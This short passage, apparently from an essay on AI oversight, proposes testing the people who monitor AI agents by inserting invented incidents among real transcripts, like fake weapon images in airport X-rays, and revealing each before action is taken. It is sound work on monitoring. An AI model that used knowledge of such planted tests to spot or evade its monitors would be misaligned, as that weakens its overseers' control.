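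Reviewers also need practice with realistic cases. In airport security, software occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a harmless bag. This deliberately puts test data in a live channel, but it is fairly safe because the software reveals the test as soon as the screener responds, before anyone searches a passenger. A company could similarly test the people who watch its AI agents by inserting invented incidents among the real transcripts. It would need to reveal each one before a reviewer shut down a real system or reported an attack that never happened.
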